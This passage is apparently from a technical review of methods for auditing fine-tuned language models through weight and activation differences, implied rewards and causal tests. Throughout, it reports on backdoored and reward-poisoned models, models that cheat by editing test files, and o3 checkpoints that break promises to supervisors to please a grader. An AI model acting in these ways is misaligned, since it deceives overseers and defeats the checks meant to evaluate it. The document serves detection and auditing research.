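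But the formula gives a reward for any two models, provided that the starting model gives every answer some probability. If an analyst defines the reward as β log(π/π₀), the changed model is automatically optimal for it, even if the change came from copying examples or adding random noise to the weights. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that the reward can be recovered from the optimal policy, but the formula doesn't test whether a given model is optimal, whereas the controller with a gain of 1.5 at least produced an impossible penalty. An implied reward is therefore no evidence of reward training, though a simple preference that recurs across many prompts might be.

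### From probabilities to weight differences

If the weight difference is small, calculus gives an approximation to the log ratio. Writing Δθ for the whole difference as one list of numbers,

log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) ≈ Δθ·∇log π₀(y|x).

The gradient ∇log π₀(y|x) lists how sensitive the answer's log probability is to each weight. Putting this into the formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) ≈ β Δθ·∇log π₀(y|x) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

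The weight difference is a list of coefficients in a linear scoring rule. For example, a model might score each answer using two weights, one for mentioning chocolate and one for every hundred words of length, and make high-scoring answers more probable. If training changes these weights by 0.3 and 0.1 and β is 1, the implied reward is 0.3 for chocolate and 0.1 for each hundred words. In a real network, the sensitivity to a single weight has no such simple meaning, so an analyst can calculate the total score but can't read the reward from the coefficients one by one.

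A linear score has the advantage that it splits exactly into contributions from each part of the weight difference. Let a_t be the activation entering a matrix at token t, and g_t the sensitivity of the answer's log probability to the matrix's output there. A singular component σuvᵀ of the weight change then contributes

σ × the sum over tokens of (u·g_t)(v·a_t).

In the earlier example of a dormant change, σ was 3 and v·a was 2 when the trigger was present. If u·g is 0.1 at that token, the component raises the answer's log probability by about 0.6. Without the trigger, v·a is 0, so the component contributes nothing.

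An auditor could use this to rank directions by how much they favour recipes with chocolate over matching recipes without it, instead of by singular value. A preference too weak to appear among the leading directions might then rank near the top. But the auditor would need to suspect the preference already and have prompts that activate it.

The approximation gets worse as the weight change grows. In the earlier example, where the output is the product of two weights, the linear formula gives a gain of 4 instead of 5 when both weights rise from 2 to 3, but 0.40 instead of 0.41 when they rise only to 2.1. Reward training usually changes weights much less than supervised training does, which reduces the error, but the linear version of CLIP lost a lot of accuracy. An auditor can measure the error by running both models and comparing the exact log ratio with the linear score.

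### Reward training as regression

Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, gives another reason to treat weight changes as coefficients. An ordinary gradient step moves the weights in the direction that most increases average reward for a given step length. That length depends on arbitrary units, since an engineer could rescale a weight without changing what the model can do. The natural gradient instead measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities of the model's actions.

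Kakade proves that the natural gradient is the list of coefficients w that minimises the average of

(w·∇log π(a|s) − Q(s,a))²,

where Q(s,a) is the future reward expected after taking action a in state s, measured relative to the long-run average. In other words, it is a linear regression of the value of actions on the sensitivities of their log probabilities. The advantage of an action is its value minus the average value of the actions the policy takes in that state. Because the sensitivities average to zero in each state, regressing the advantage gives the same coefficients.

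Kakade also shows that a small step of size α multiplies each action's probability by about 1 + αw·∇log π. The log ratio of the new probability to the old is therefore about α times the fitted advantage. This matches the implied-reward formula for an answer that gets one score, with 1/α in place of β.

A regression can fit only patterns that its variables can express. In the example with three answers, the model might have just one trainable weight, which raises the scores of B and C together.

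| Answer | Probability | Sensitivity to the weight | True advantage | Fitted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The best coefficient is 0.4, so the step makes B more probable even though B earned no reward. An analyst who worked back from the weight change would conclude that the reward favoured B and C equally. A large network can change in far more ways than this one, but the same thing can happen wherever two kinds of answer depend on the same weights.

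The argument from a language model's weight difference to its reward therefore combines published results with further calculation.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The log ratio gives the reward, apart from a term for the prompt | Published by Rafailov and colleagues, for an optimal model |
| The weight difference gives the log ratio | Standard approximation for small changes |
| A natural-gradient step is a regression on action values | Published by Kakade |
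| Regressing the advantage gives the same step | Short deduction from Kakade's proof |
| Each singular component contributes separately to the score | Calculation from the approximation, not an experimental result |

### When training stops early

The formula assumes an optimal model, but a model that is still improving when training ends is not yet optimal. In the best case, this affects only the scale of the recovered reward. If the three-answer model stops when its log ratios differ by 0.5 instead of 1, the analyst recovers a reward half as large but with the right pattern.

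Ordinary gradient training can also distort the pattern. Suppose 90 per cent of the training prompts ask for recipes and 10 per cent ask for poems, each kind depends on its own weight, and the reward gap is the same for both. The first gradient step is nine times larger for the recipe weight, so the implied reward for a good recipe would be nine times that for a good poem. With a natural-gradient step, the two implied rewards would be equal. Language-model developers usually use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately, so neither case describes their training exactly.

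In an extreme example from Kakade, an agent moves between two states, i and j, and receives a reward of 1 per step for staying at i and 2 for staying at j. It initially spends 80 per cent of its time at i. Ordinary gradient training strengthened staying at i faster, simply because the agent was there more often, and the time spent at j fell from 20 per cent to as little as one step in ten million. The average reward stayed near 1 for a very long time before the agent found the better policy. Training with the natural gradient reached that policy about ten million times sooner. Anyone who examined the agent during the plateau and assumed it was optimal would have inferred that staying at i gave the higher reward.

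Some developers leave out the penalty on divergence, so there is no β to recover. In the three-answer example, further training would then push the probability of C towards 1, and the log ratios for A and B would keep falling. The gap would depend partly on when the developer stopped training.

### Transformers that reduce an inner loss

Some researchers have looked for an objective in what the weights compute, rather than in how training changed the outputs. They study in-context learning, where a network learns a rule from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. One hypothesis is that the network fits a small temporary model to those examples by gradient descent, thereby reducing an inner loss.

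Suppose the input contains two examples of a rule, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the value at x = 3. A simple learner could predict y = wx, starting from w = 0, and measure its loss as

L(w) = ((w·1 − 2)² + (w·2 − 4)²)/4.

One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.3 gives w = (0.3/2)(1·2 + 2·4) = 1.5. The loss falls from 5 to 0.31, and the prediction at x = 3 is 4.5, part of the way to the correct 6.

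A linear attention layer can get the same answer without calculating w. It multiplies the new x by each example's x, which gives 3 and 6. It then multiplies each of these by that example's y and adds the results, giving 3·2 + 6·4 = 30, and multiplies the sum by 0.15 to get 4.5. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows how to set the weights of such a layer so that it always performs one gradient step on this kind of loss. The weights determine the procedure and the learning rate, and the rule comes from the input. The layer never calculates the loss, so the loss is implicit, like the controller's target.

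They then trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems and compared it with the design. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights approximately matched the designed ones, and averaging the two sets did not change the loss. When the inputs were larger than those in training, the layer's errors grew in the same way as those of gradient descent. This is strong evidence that the layer performs gradient descent, because two different procedures that give similar results on familiar problems would probably fail differently on unfamiliar ones.

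The match is looser in deeper models. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, so von Oswald and colleagues compared them with a modified version that also transforms the inputs at each step. This version matched the networks' behaviour closely once they had tuned its settings, including ten extra parameters for a five-layer network. But a simple rescaling no longer made the five-layer network's weights interchangeable with the designed ones. The match was also worse with softmax attention, the type used in most language models.

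In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained networks only to predict the next observation from a randomly generated dynamical system. They call an optimiser that training creates inside a network a "mesa-optimizer". The match with their theory was again nearly exact for one linear layer. In deeper linear networks, 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy, but the resulting formula was hard to relate to the theory.

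The evidence for full transformers is less direct. Predictions read out by simple decoders came closer to the correct one at successive layers, as they would over an optimiser's steps. The transformers' prediction error also fell with longer inputs almost exactly as the proposed algorithm's did. However, any two near-optimal methods would have similar error curves, whatever they do internally.

Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks ordinary regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. An optimiser that predicts each item from the one before would also fit a rule from y₁ to x₂, though the two are unrelated. The networks did worse than a proper regression method, and their errors rose before falling. A least-squares learner given the same sequence made similar errors. The inner loss therefore predicts how the networks fail on a task they were not trained for, which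 is much better evidence for that loss than their success on familiar tasks.

Inferring a network's inner procedure from its training procedure is risky. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that is trained to imitate a gradient-descent teacher but learns a variant that rescales the gradient. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from a collection of Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one.

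When the collection contained few chains, the network memorised them and used the input to identify the right one. When it contained many, the network counted which states had followed the current one earlier in the input. With an intermediate number, the network first learned to count and later switched to memorising. The circuits differed even though the training loss had the same form in every case.

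There is also little evidence that large language models learn from their inputs by gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent on the same examples in LLaMA-7B and found that the two changed the model's output probabilities differently. In-context learning was also sensitive to the order of the examples, whereas gradient descent on the whole set is not. Shen et al. consider the equivalence of the two an open hypothesis.

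They also point out that at LLaMA's size, over 99.99 per cent of the entries in two of the designed matrices would be zero, and that real weights are far less sparse. This objection is weaker, because rotating the network's internal axes would fill in most of the zeros without changing what the network computes.

Even in the small networks where the match is good, the inner loss measures errors in prediction. The match shows that weights can make a network pursue an objective without any activation representing that objective as a number. But those networks could not act on the systems they predicted, so the result is not evidence of a target in the outside world.

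### Rewards that share a best policy

Some rewards remain indistinguishable even if training finishes and the analyst knows the environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to a reward leave the best policy the same. One is multiplying every reward by a positive number. Another is to assign each state s a potential Φ(s), and add

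Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each move. (If later rewards are discounted, the first term is discounted too.) Suppose an agent goes from A to B to C and earns 1 only for reaching C. If B has a potential of 5 and the other states have 0, the agent now earns 5 for reaching B and −4 for going on to C. The total is still 1, and going back to A would cancel the 5. An analyst who recovered this version might report that training had strongly favoured reaching B.

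Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of change can alter the best policy in some environments. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the proof relies on an assumption about which moves between states are possible. In a particular environment, more rewards may therefore share a best policy. For example, a reward for visiting a state the agent can never reach would not affect its policy.

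Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that several rewards often fit expert behaviour or comparisons between courses of action equally well, even with infinite data. A complete set of weights determines how a model responds to every input, so having the weights is like having unlimited demonstrations. An analyst who uses them only to work out the policy therefore faces the same limit. Evidence about how the network computes its actions might help, as it did in distinguishing a stored setpoint from a settling point.

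The analyst also has to assume how well the model pursues its reward. A controller with a gain of 0.4 is optimal for a price ratio of about 0.27. The same gain could also come from a flawed controller for a ratio of 0.5 that always applies only 80 per cent of the best action, or from a system that seeks high costs but always chooses the worst action for getting them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation does not resolve this ambiguity, because absurd combinations of preferences and irrationality can be as simple as the sensible one. The analyst needs further assumptions, such as that training made the model better at earning its reward.

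Even if these assumptions hold, the recovered reward describes what training favoured, which the network may not pursue. A model that adds chocolate out of habit and one that adds it to raise its score could have the same implied reward on ordinary recipe prompts. They might differ on a prompt stating that the scoring rule now penalises chocolate, but the analyst would have to think of that prompt and run it.

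## Testing whether the finding is a target

A token readout, a self-description or a recovered reward gives an auditor only a candidate, a part of the weight difference that may be responsible for a behaviour or for a target behind it. To test whether the candidate causes the behaviour, the auditor can remove it from the trained model and add it alone to the reference model. Changing the situation tests whether the behaviour serves a target, regardless of which weights produce it. To connect the weights with the target, the auditor has to edit the candidate and correctly predict how much the outcome will change.

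### Remove the candidate change

The auditor sets the suspected weights back to their reference values and repeats the prompts that produced the behaviour. If the behaviour disappears and the model's other abilities remain intact, the behaviour depended on that change. If the behaviour stays, the change may be a by-product of training, or it may be one of several changes that can each produce the behaviour.

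Khilar's readable traces of triggers fail this test. The backdoor still worked on 97 per cent of prompts with the trigger after Khilar restored every scanned weight. The scan skips many changed weights in the same part of the network, so these were not restored. Khilar then reset whole layers and found no block of four layers that the backdoor needed. In three models, disabling the backdoor took resets covering 7, 9 and 15 layers. Another model had lost its backdoor during an attempt to disguise it, but its trigger still ranked first in the scan.

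Khilar had more success with an edit that stops the first six layers from responding to the recovered token. Across 17 models, it cut the trigger's average success rate from 100 to 14 per cent, and 14 models lost the backdoor without losing accuracy. But the same edit with a random token cut the rate to 65 per cent, so part of the effect did not depend on finding the right token. In a separate test on six models, deleting the recovered token from the prompt worked about as well as the edit. The edit may therefore stop the model from detecting the trigger without removing the behaviour that the trigger sets off.

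Removal can also affect more than the target. When Khilar subtracted a task vector for agreeing with users, the trigger's success rate fell to 3 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from 87 to 67 per cent.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the best place to edit a behaviour is the place where the network stores it. The test used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence ("Paris"), copies clean activations back in at one group of layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then tried to overwrite the fact by editing a single layer, and compared the editing results with the tracing results.

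At the layer that editors usually choose, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to overwrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, trace strength and editing success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

The editing method worked well at nearly every layer, which left little variation in success for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other methods and tasks, including erasing facts, where success varied more, but tracing still explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that has built up in others.

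Causal tracing locates information in activations, so this result doesn't directly test weight differences. The result may also depend on the kind of ability. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that location is a useful guide for removing factual knowledge, which it attributes mainly to MLP layers, but not for removing skills that depend on attention, because the circuits for those skills move during further training.

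### Add the candidate change alone

The opposite test adds only the candidate part of the weight difference to the reference model. If the behaviour appears, the candidate is sufficient to produce it in that model. If it doesn't, the candidate may have no role, or it may work only in combination with other changes.

A part can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a model shows a behaviour whenever an internal signal reaches 1, and training made two changes, A and B, that both add to the signal.

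| Changes present | Signal if each adds 1 | Signal if each adds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 (behaviour) | 0.6 |
| B only | 1 (behaviour) | 0.6 |
| Both | 2 (behaviour) | 1.2 (behaviour) |

In the middle column, A produces the behaviour alone, but removing A from the trained model does not stop it because B is still there. In the right-hand column, removing either change stops the behaviour, but neither produces it alone. In either case, an auditor who ran only one of the two tests could wrongly dismiss A.

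In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of dependence in real models. They fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about films and actors, then ran the pretrained models with the fine-tuned weights swapped in only at chosen words. In some cases, using the new weights only while the model read the first actor's name was enough. In others, using them only at the last word before the answer was enough. Using them at both places nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places gave accuracy near zero, so the model needed them in at least one of the two.

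A weight transplant is also a more general test than copying an activation. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compares the two by moving an attention head from a late training checkpoint to earlier ones. Copying the head's output tests whether that output is enough on one prompt, whereas copying its weights tests whether the head can compute something useful from the earlier model's own activations.

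The best evidence for reasoning comes from Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. In six sets of models, they used activations to find consecutive layers that reasoning training had reorganised. They copied those layers, between 15 and 35 per cent of the network, into an instruction-tuned model with the same architecture. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on average, whereas copying the same number of layers from elsewhere in the network lowered it. With the chosen layers, the models still solved 91.9 per cent of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2 per cent with the other layers.

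This is a partial pass for a skill, because the gains were small and two of the six models got worse on one of the problem sets. In a related test, Lee and colleagues copied seven layers from successive checkpoints of another model, OLMo 3 7B, into its base model. The gain on one problem set peaked at 14.6 points and fell to 8.0 with the final checkpoint, perhaps because those layers had come to rely on changes elsewhere in the model.

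A successful addition is weak evidence if the auditor was free to design what to add, because a trained edit can install a behaviour in places that had no special role in it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 of 1,024 attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness. With a standard steering method, editing these heads made the model more truthful than editing random heads did. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads worked just as well. They then tried 24 single heads and found five that each worked about as well as training without any restriction on the heads.

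Copying weights that training changed leaves the auditor less freedom, as long as they keep their original strength. Cai and colleagues enlarged each direction about fivefold in their one-direction models, so these models are a weaker test of what the direction did in the trained model.

### Change the situation

A model can pass both tests and still have only a habit. To test for a target, the auditor needs a situation where a habit and a target would lead to different actions. The auditor should write down both predictions before running the model.

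An auditor can block the model's usual route. Suppose a coding model passes its tests by editing the test files, and the auditor makes those files read-only. A model with a fixed habit will keep trying to edit them or give up. A model that steers towards a passing result should look for another trick, such as hardcoding the expected outputs, while one that steers towards working code should write a correct solution.

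The auditor can also disturb the state. If a model usually flatters users, the auditor can replace the start of its answer with blunt criticism and let it continue. A habit of opening with praise would have no further effect, but a model that steers towards the user's approval should return to praise.

The auditor can also change what the model believes its training rewards. The held-out biases in Anthropic's model worked in roughly this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to measure whether a model does what its users or developers want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. The two motives produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want, so the researchers made them conflict.

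They fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented documents such as news articles, memos and style guides. One copy's documents reported that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences, so there was no behaviour to imitate. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the result is

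gap = R(grader favours it, users oppose it) − R(grader opposes it, users favour it).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Both preferences have to change because, in early trials that changed only one, models often inferred that everyone else shared it. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might not believe them or might recognise that it was being tested.

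Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. But on three longer evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader.

They then applied it to four checkpoints, without safety training, from a reward-training run of OpenAI's o3. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Results changed little for conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the increase came from later checkpoints learning the documents better.

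The clearest result concerns honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can't finish the job without it. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

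The late checkpoint already broke its promise in nearly 90 per cent of runs before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing had little effect. The model's behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, which gives the model an incentive to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models that it had trained with rewards for passing unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The next table compares their average gaps on one style choice with those of the original models, in percentage points.

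| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of cheating would not explain why these models also changed their coding style to suit the grader. This is good evidence that reward training can install something broader than a set of habits. The effect was much weaker in Kimi K2.5, whose gaps on the promise task were small or negative.

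The results do not yet show a target in the full sense. A model might defer to whatever it has read about graders but not try to get around obstacles to a high score. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that seeks approval to protect another aim. The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the added fine-tuning may have changed the models in other ways.

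A failure would be even harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often recall the documents when asked but did not always use them in a task. They also had to revise the documents and training method many times. A model that does not act on the new belief may therefore have a fixed habit, or may never have absorbed the belief.

This experiment also doesn't identify any weights. To test whether a candidate weight difference is responsible for the gap, an auditor could remove that difference from the late checkpoint and repeat the experiment. If it is responsible, the gap should shrink towards its value at the early checkpoint.

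### Edit the candidate and predict the result

The most demanding test is to predict how far an edit to the candidate will shift the model's target outcome, make the edit, and check both the size of the shift and whether the model is otherwise as capable as before. Passing would be strong evidence that the candidate helps set the target. If the shift differs from the prediction, the auditor's account of the candidate is wrong or incomplete. If the model becomes much less capable, the edit may have damaged it rather than changed its target.

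Suppose the auditor believes that raising b from 10 to 12 moved the two-weight controller's resting value from 20 to 24. Raising b only to 11 should then give a resting value of 22 without a leak and 18.3 with one. Without a leak, the controller should also still halve its remaining distance at every step. Lowering k to 0.455 would also give 22 without a leak, but the controller would then cover only 45 per cent of the remaining distance per step, so the auditor can distinguish the two edits by checking competence as well as the outcome.

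Anyone with o3's weights could make a similar prediction. Højmark and colleagues measure gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so that rates near 0 or 100 per cent remain comparable. The log-odds gap in promise-breaking was about 0.7 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one. Suppose an auditor subtracts the early weights from the late ones and finds a component of the difference that seems to account for the whole increase. If effects on log-odds add, removing half of that component from the late weights should lower the gap to about 2.5 without making the model worse at coding. A stronger test would be an edit designed to make the model follow users instead, which should turn the gap negative.

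None of the weight-difference studies described so far has passed this test. Khilar's edit removed a behaviour and usually preserved accuracy, but didn't redirect a target. Lee and colleagues transferred a skill and checked competence, but didn't predict the size of the gain. Contrastive weight steering changes traits such as flattery, but nobody has shown that it moves an outcome the model returns to after a disturbance.

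*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compares two adapters trained on the same corrections to an AI agent's mistakes, one restricted to layers that earlier causal tests had identified and one covering every layer. The researchers set six criteria for the comparison before any run, including a limit on how many weights the restricted adapter could train. The results were mixed, and some of the all-layer adapters damaged other abilities without any obvious sign. Because the adapters were newly trained, even a clear success would not have shown what an existing weight difference contained.

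### What an audit report should state

- The reference. The report should name both checkpoints, the training between them and any stand-in that the auditor built.
- The controls. These include the clean fine-tunes, whether they saw the suspect's prompts, and the effect of random edits. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) compares each edit with random ones because larger components produce stronger edits, which can make methods look better or worse than they are.
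- The candidates tried. An auditor who tests 6,804 directions, the number in the earlier example of Qwen3-8B, and accepts any result with a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance should expect about 340 false findings. The report should give the number of candidates and describe how the auditor chose among them, and it should confirm the chosen one on new prompts.
- The causal tests. For each test, the report should give the prediction, the strength of the edit, and its effects on both the behaviour and general competence. Passing the removal and addition tests supports a claim about what causes a behaviour, but not a claim that the model has a target.
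- The failures. The report should list tests that failed, tests that nobody ran, and attempts that the auditor abandoned. If a belief or an edit had no effect, it should include the evidence that the model had absorbed the belief or that the edit was strong enough to matter.

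## What weights show that activations do not

An auditor who has both sets of weights can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations or outputs. These comparisons are often simpler than decomposing a weight difference, and some work very well. Weight-based methods are worth the extra effort only if they find something that these comparisons would miss.

### Averaging the change in activations

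Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtract activations instead of weights. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, and record the residual stream halfway through the network at each of the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts, which gives one vector for each of the five positions.
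3. Decode each vector into words. One decoder is the logit lens. Another, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt made of repeated tokens and records which token the model predicts next.
4. Add an enlarged copy of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and see how the answers change.

Averaging over texts removes most effects that depend on the particular text and keeps those that fine-tuning adds to every text. If training on baking documents shifts a model's activations slightly towards baking at every token, that shift remains in the average. But a behaviour that shifts the activations by 10 units on one text in 10,000 adds only 0.001 units to the average.

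The group tested the method on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. One had learned to prefer cats from training only on lists of numbers, and its decoded words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A GPT-5 agent then tried to work out what each model had learned from fine-tuning. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had identified the broad objective.

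| Agent's evidence | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To test whether the fine-tuned models use this constant shift, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each activation along the average difference with the base model's value. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the shift is a form of overfitting. Every document in the fine-tuning data concerned the same subject, so a model could lower its loss by making that subject more likely in every context. The third model's result on ordinary text was unclear because replacing its activations along almost any direction disrupted it.

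### Why narrow fine-tunes are easy to read

If the traces come from overfitting to one subject, they should fade when the training data is more varied. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding a tenth as much web text greatly reduced the traces, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. In one model, the added text also weakened the false belief, so the traces there may have faded partly because there was less to find. The other models kept more of the belief while their traces faded.

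Broad training resembling ordinary chat tuning left few or no traces. The group also subtracted the original pretrained model instead of the chat model, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tune. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before, so a small fine-tune on one subject had left a stronger mark than all of the chat training.

They warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be unrealistically easy to read, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour. The warning also applies to tests of weight-based methods. In the backdoored models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, 20 to 50 per cent of the training examples demonstrated the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect the leading weight directions in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune to describe mainly the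 legitimate part, but they did not test how quickly their results worsen as the backdoor's share shrinks.

### Crosscoders

An average blends everything that fine-tuning changed into one vector per position. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, which describes each pair of activations as a combination of a few features from a shared dictionary. Each feature has one direction in the base model, d_base, and another in the fine-tuned model, d_tuned. Their lengths show which model uses the feature:

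R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖).

A feature with lengths 1 and 1 has R = 0.5 and is common to both models. A feature with lengths 0.1 and 1.9 has R = 0.05, so it belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning may have introduced it.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that standard crosscoders miss narrow fine-tunes because they can use only a limited number of features at a time, and training favours the features that most reduce the average error in reconstructing activations. Suppose there is room for one more feature. A common feature would reduce the squared error by 1 on half of all tokens, an average of 0.5. A feature specific to the fine-tune would reduce it by 4 on 1 per cent of tokens, an average of 0.04. Training would select the common feature, even though an auditor needs the one specific to the fine-tune.

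Their version adds a second error to the training, which measures how badly the dictionary predicts the difference between the two models' activations:

‖(a_tuned − a_base) − (D_tuned − D_base)z‖².

Here a is an activation, D contains a model's feature directions, and z lists how strongly each feature is active. The method reserves a fifth of the dictionary for features common to both models and excludes those features from this second error, so the other four-fifths have to account for the difference. Each model also answers general prompts, and both models are then run on all the answers, so any effect of fine-tuning on ordinary answers appears in the text as well as in the activations.

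Kassem and colleagues report that their method outperformed others based on sparse autoencoders and matched the Activation Difference Lens on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. To check the features, they added them to the model's activations, which brought out the fine-tuned behaviour, or subtracted them, which suppressed it. In the model that prefers cats, the method picked up the format of the training data as well as the preference. One of the strongest features responded to cats together with game scores and levels, and another responded to bare numbers.

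Matching a simple average is a modest result for a dictionary trained on about 200 million tokens. By default, those tokens included the fine-tuning data. An outside auditor would not have that data, but the group reports that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. A dictionary should be most useful when a training run has made several changes, because it can assign them to different features.

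### Comparing output scores

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens, without using internal activations. It runs both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and, at each of the first 30 positions in each text, lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most. It then ranks all tokens by how many of these lists include them.

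This can reveal a change that ordinary answers do not show. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" from one in a billion to one in a million, the model will still almost never write the word, but "chocolate" may appear in many of the lists.

Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution experiment with amounts of ordinary text ranging from none to twice the amount of fine-tuning data. At every mixture, their method returned a larger share of relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens did, and an agent given those words scored higher. So even though the activation average fails on diluted fine-tunes, that does not mean ordinary text contains no trace of them.

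They also tried the method on an open copy of Anthropic's model with 52 reward-model biases. The top tokens related to at least a third of the biases. The first four were spellings of "AI", and others included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and several chemical elements, which correspond to a supposed preference for quoting atomic numbers. With Spanish or multilingual text, colour words appeared, and one bias that was left out of the exploitation training concerns colour words in Spanish answers.

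This count looks much better than the three biases that rank truncation recovered, but the two counts measure different things. The token "Kotlin" names the subject of a bias but doesn't show that reward models supposedly penalise one feature of the language. Kocher and colleagues could connect the token to the bias because they had the list of biases. Like the weight readouts, the tokens may also reflect only what the model had read about.

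Another experiment shows how closely the tokens can follow the training text. The researchers used a variant that groups tokens that tend to rise together, and applied it to a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments. One group contained mostly baking words, another mostly coding words, and a third almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents.

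### Inputs that nobody ran

All these methods run text through the models, so they can miss a behaviour that the text doesn't elicit. Zhong and Raghunathan give an example using one of the five reward-poisoned models, which refuses harmful requests unless they contain a trigger. They took 313 harmful requests and wrote a similar harmless request for each. They then recorded activations from every layer, at the point where the model begins its answer, for the harmful requests, the harmless ones, and the harmful ones with the trigger added.

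They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The first two components separated the triggered requests from the rest when all 313 were included, but not when only 10 were.

A short calculation shows why the number matters. If the trigger shifts an activation by a distance d and a fraction p of the requests contain it, the shift adds

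p(1 − p)d²

to the variance in that direction. With 313 triggered requests out of 939, this is 0.222d². With 10 out of 636, it is about 0.015d², roughly a fourteenth as much. The contrast between harmful and harmless requests is large in both sets, so it dominates the components when triggered requests are rare.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried directions based on pairs of contrasting sentences, such as a request for cheerful words and a request for curses. These directions separated harmful from harmless requests but did not cleanly separate requests with the trigger from those without it. The twelfth-strongest output direction of one attention matrix's weight difference did, for both harmful and harmless requests.

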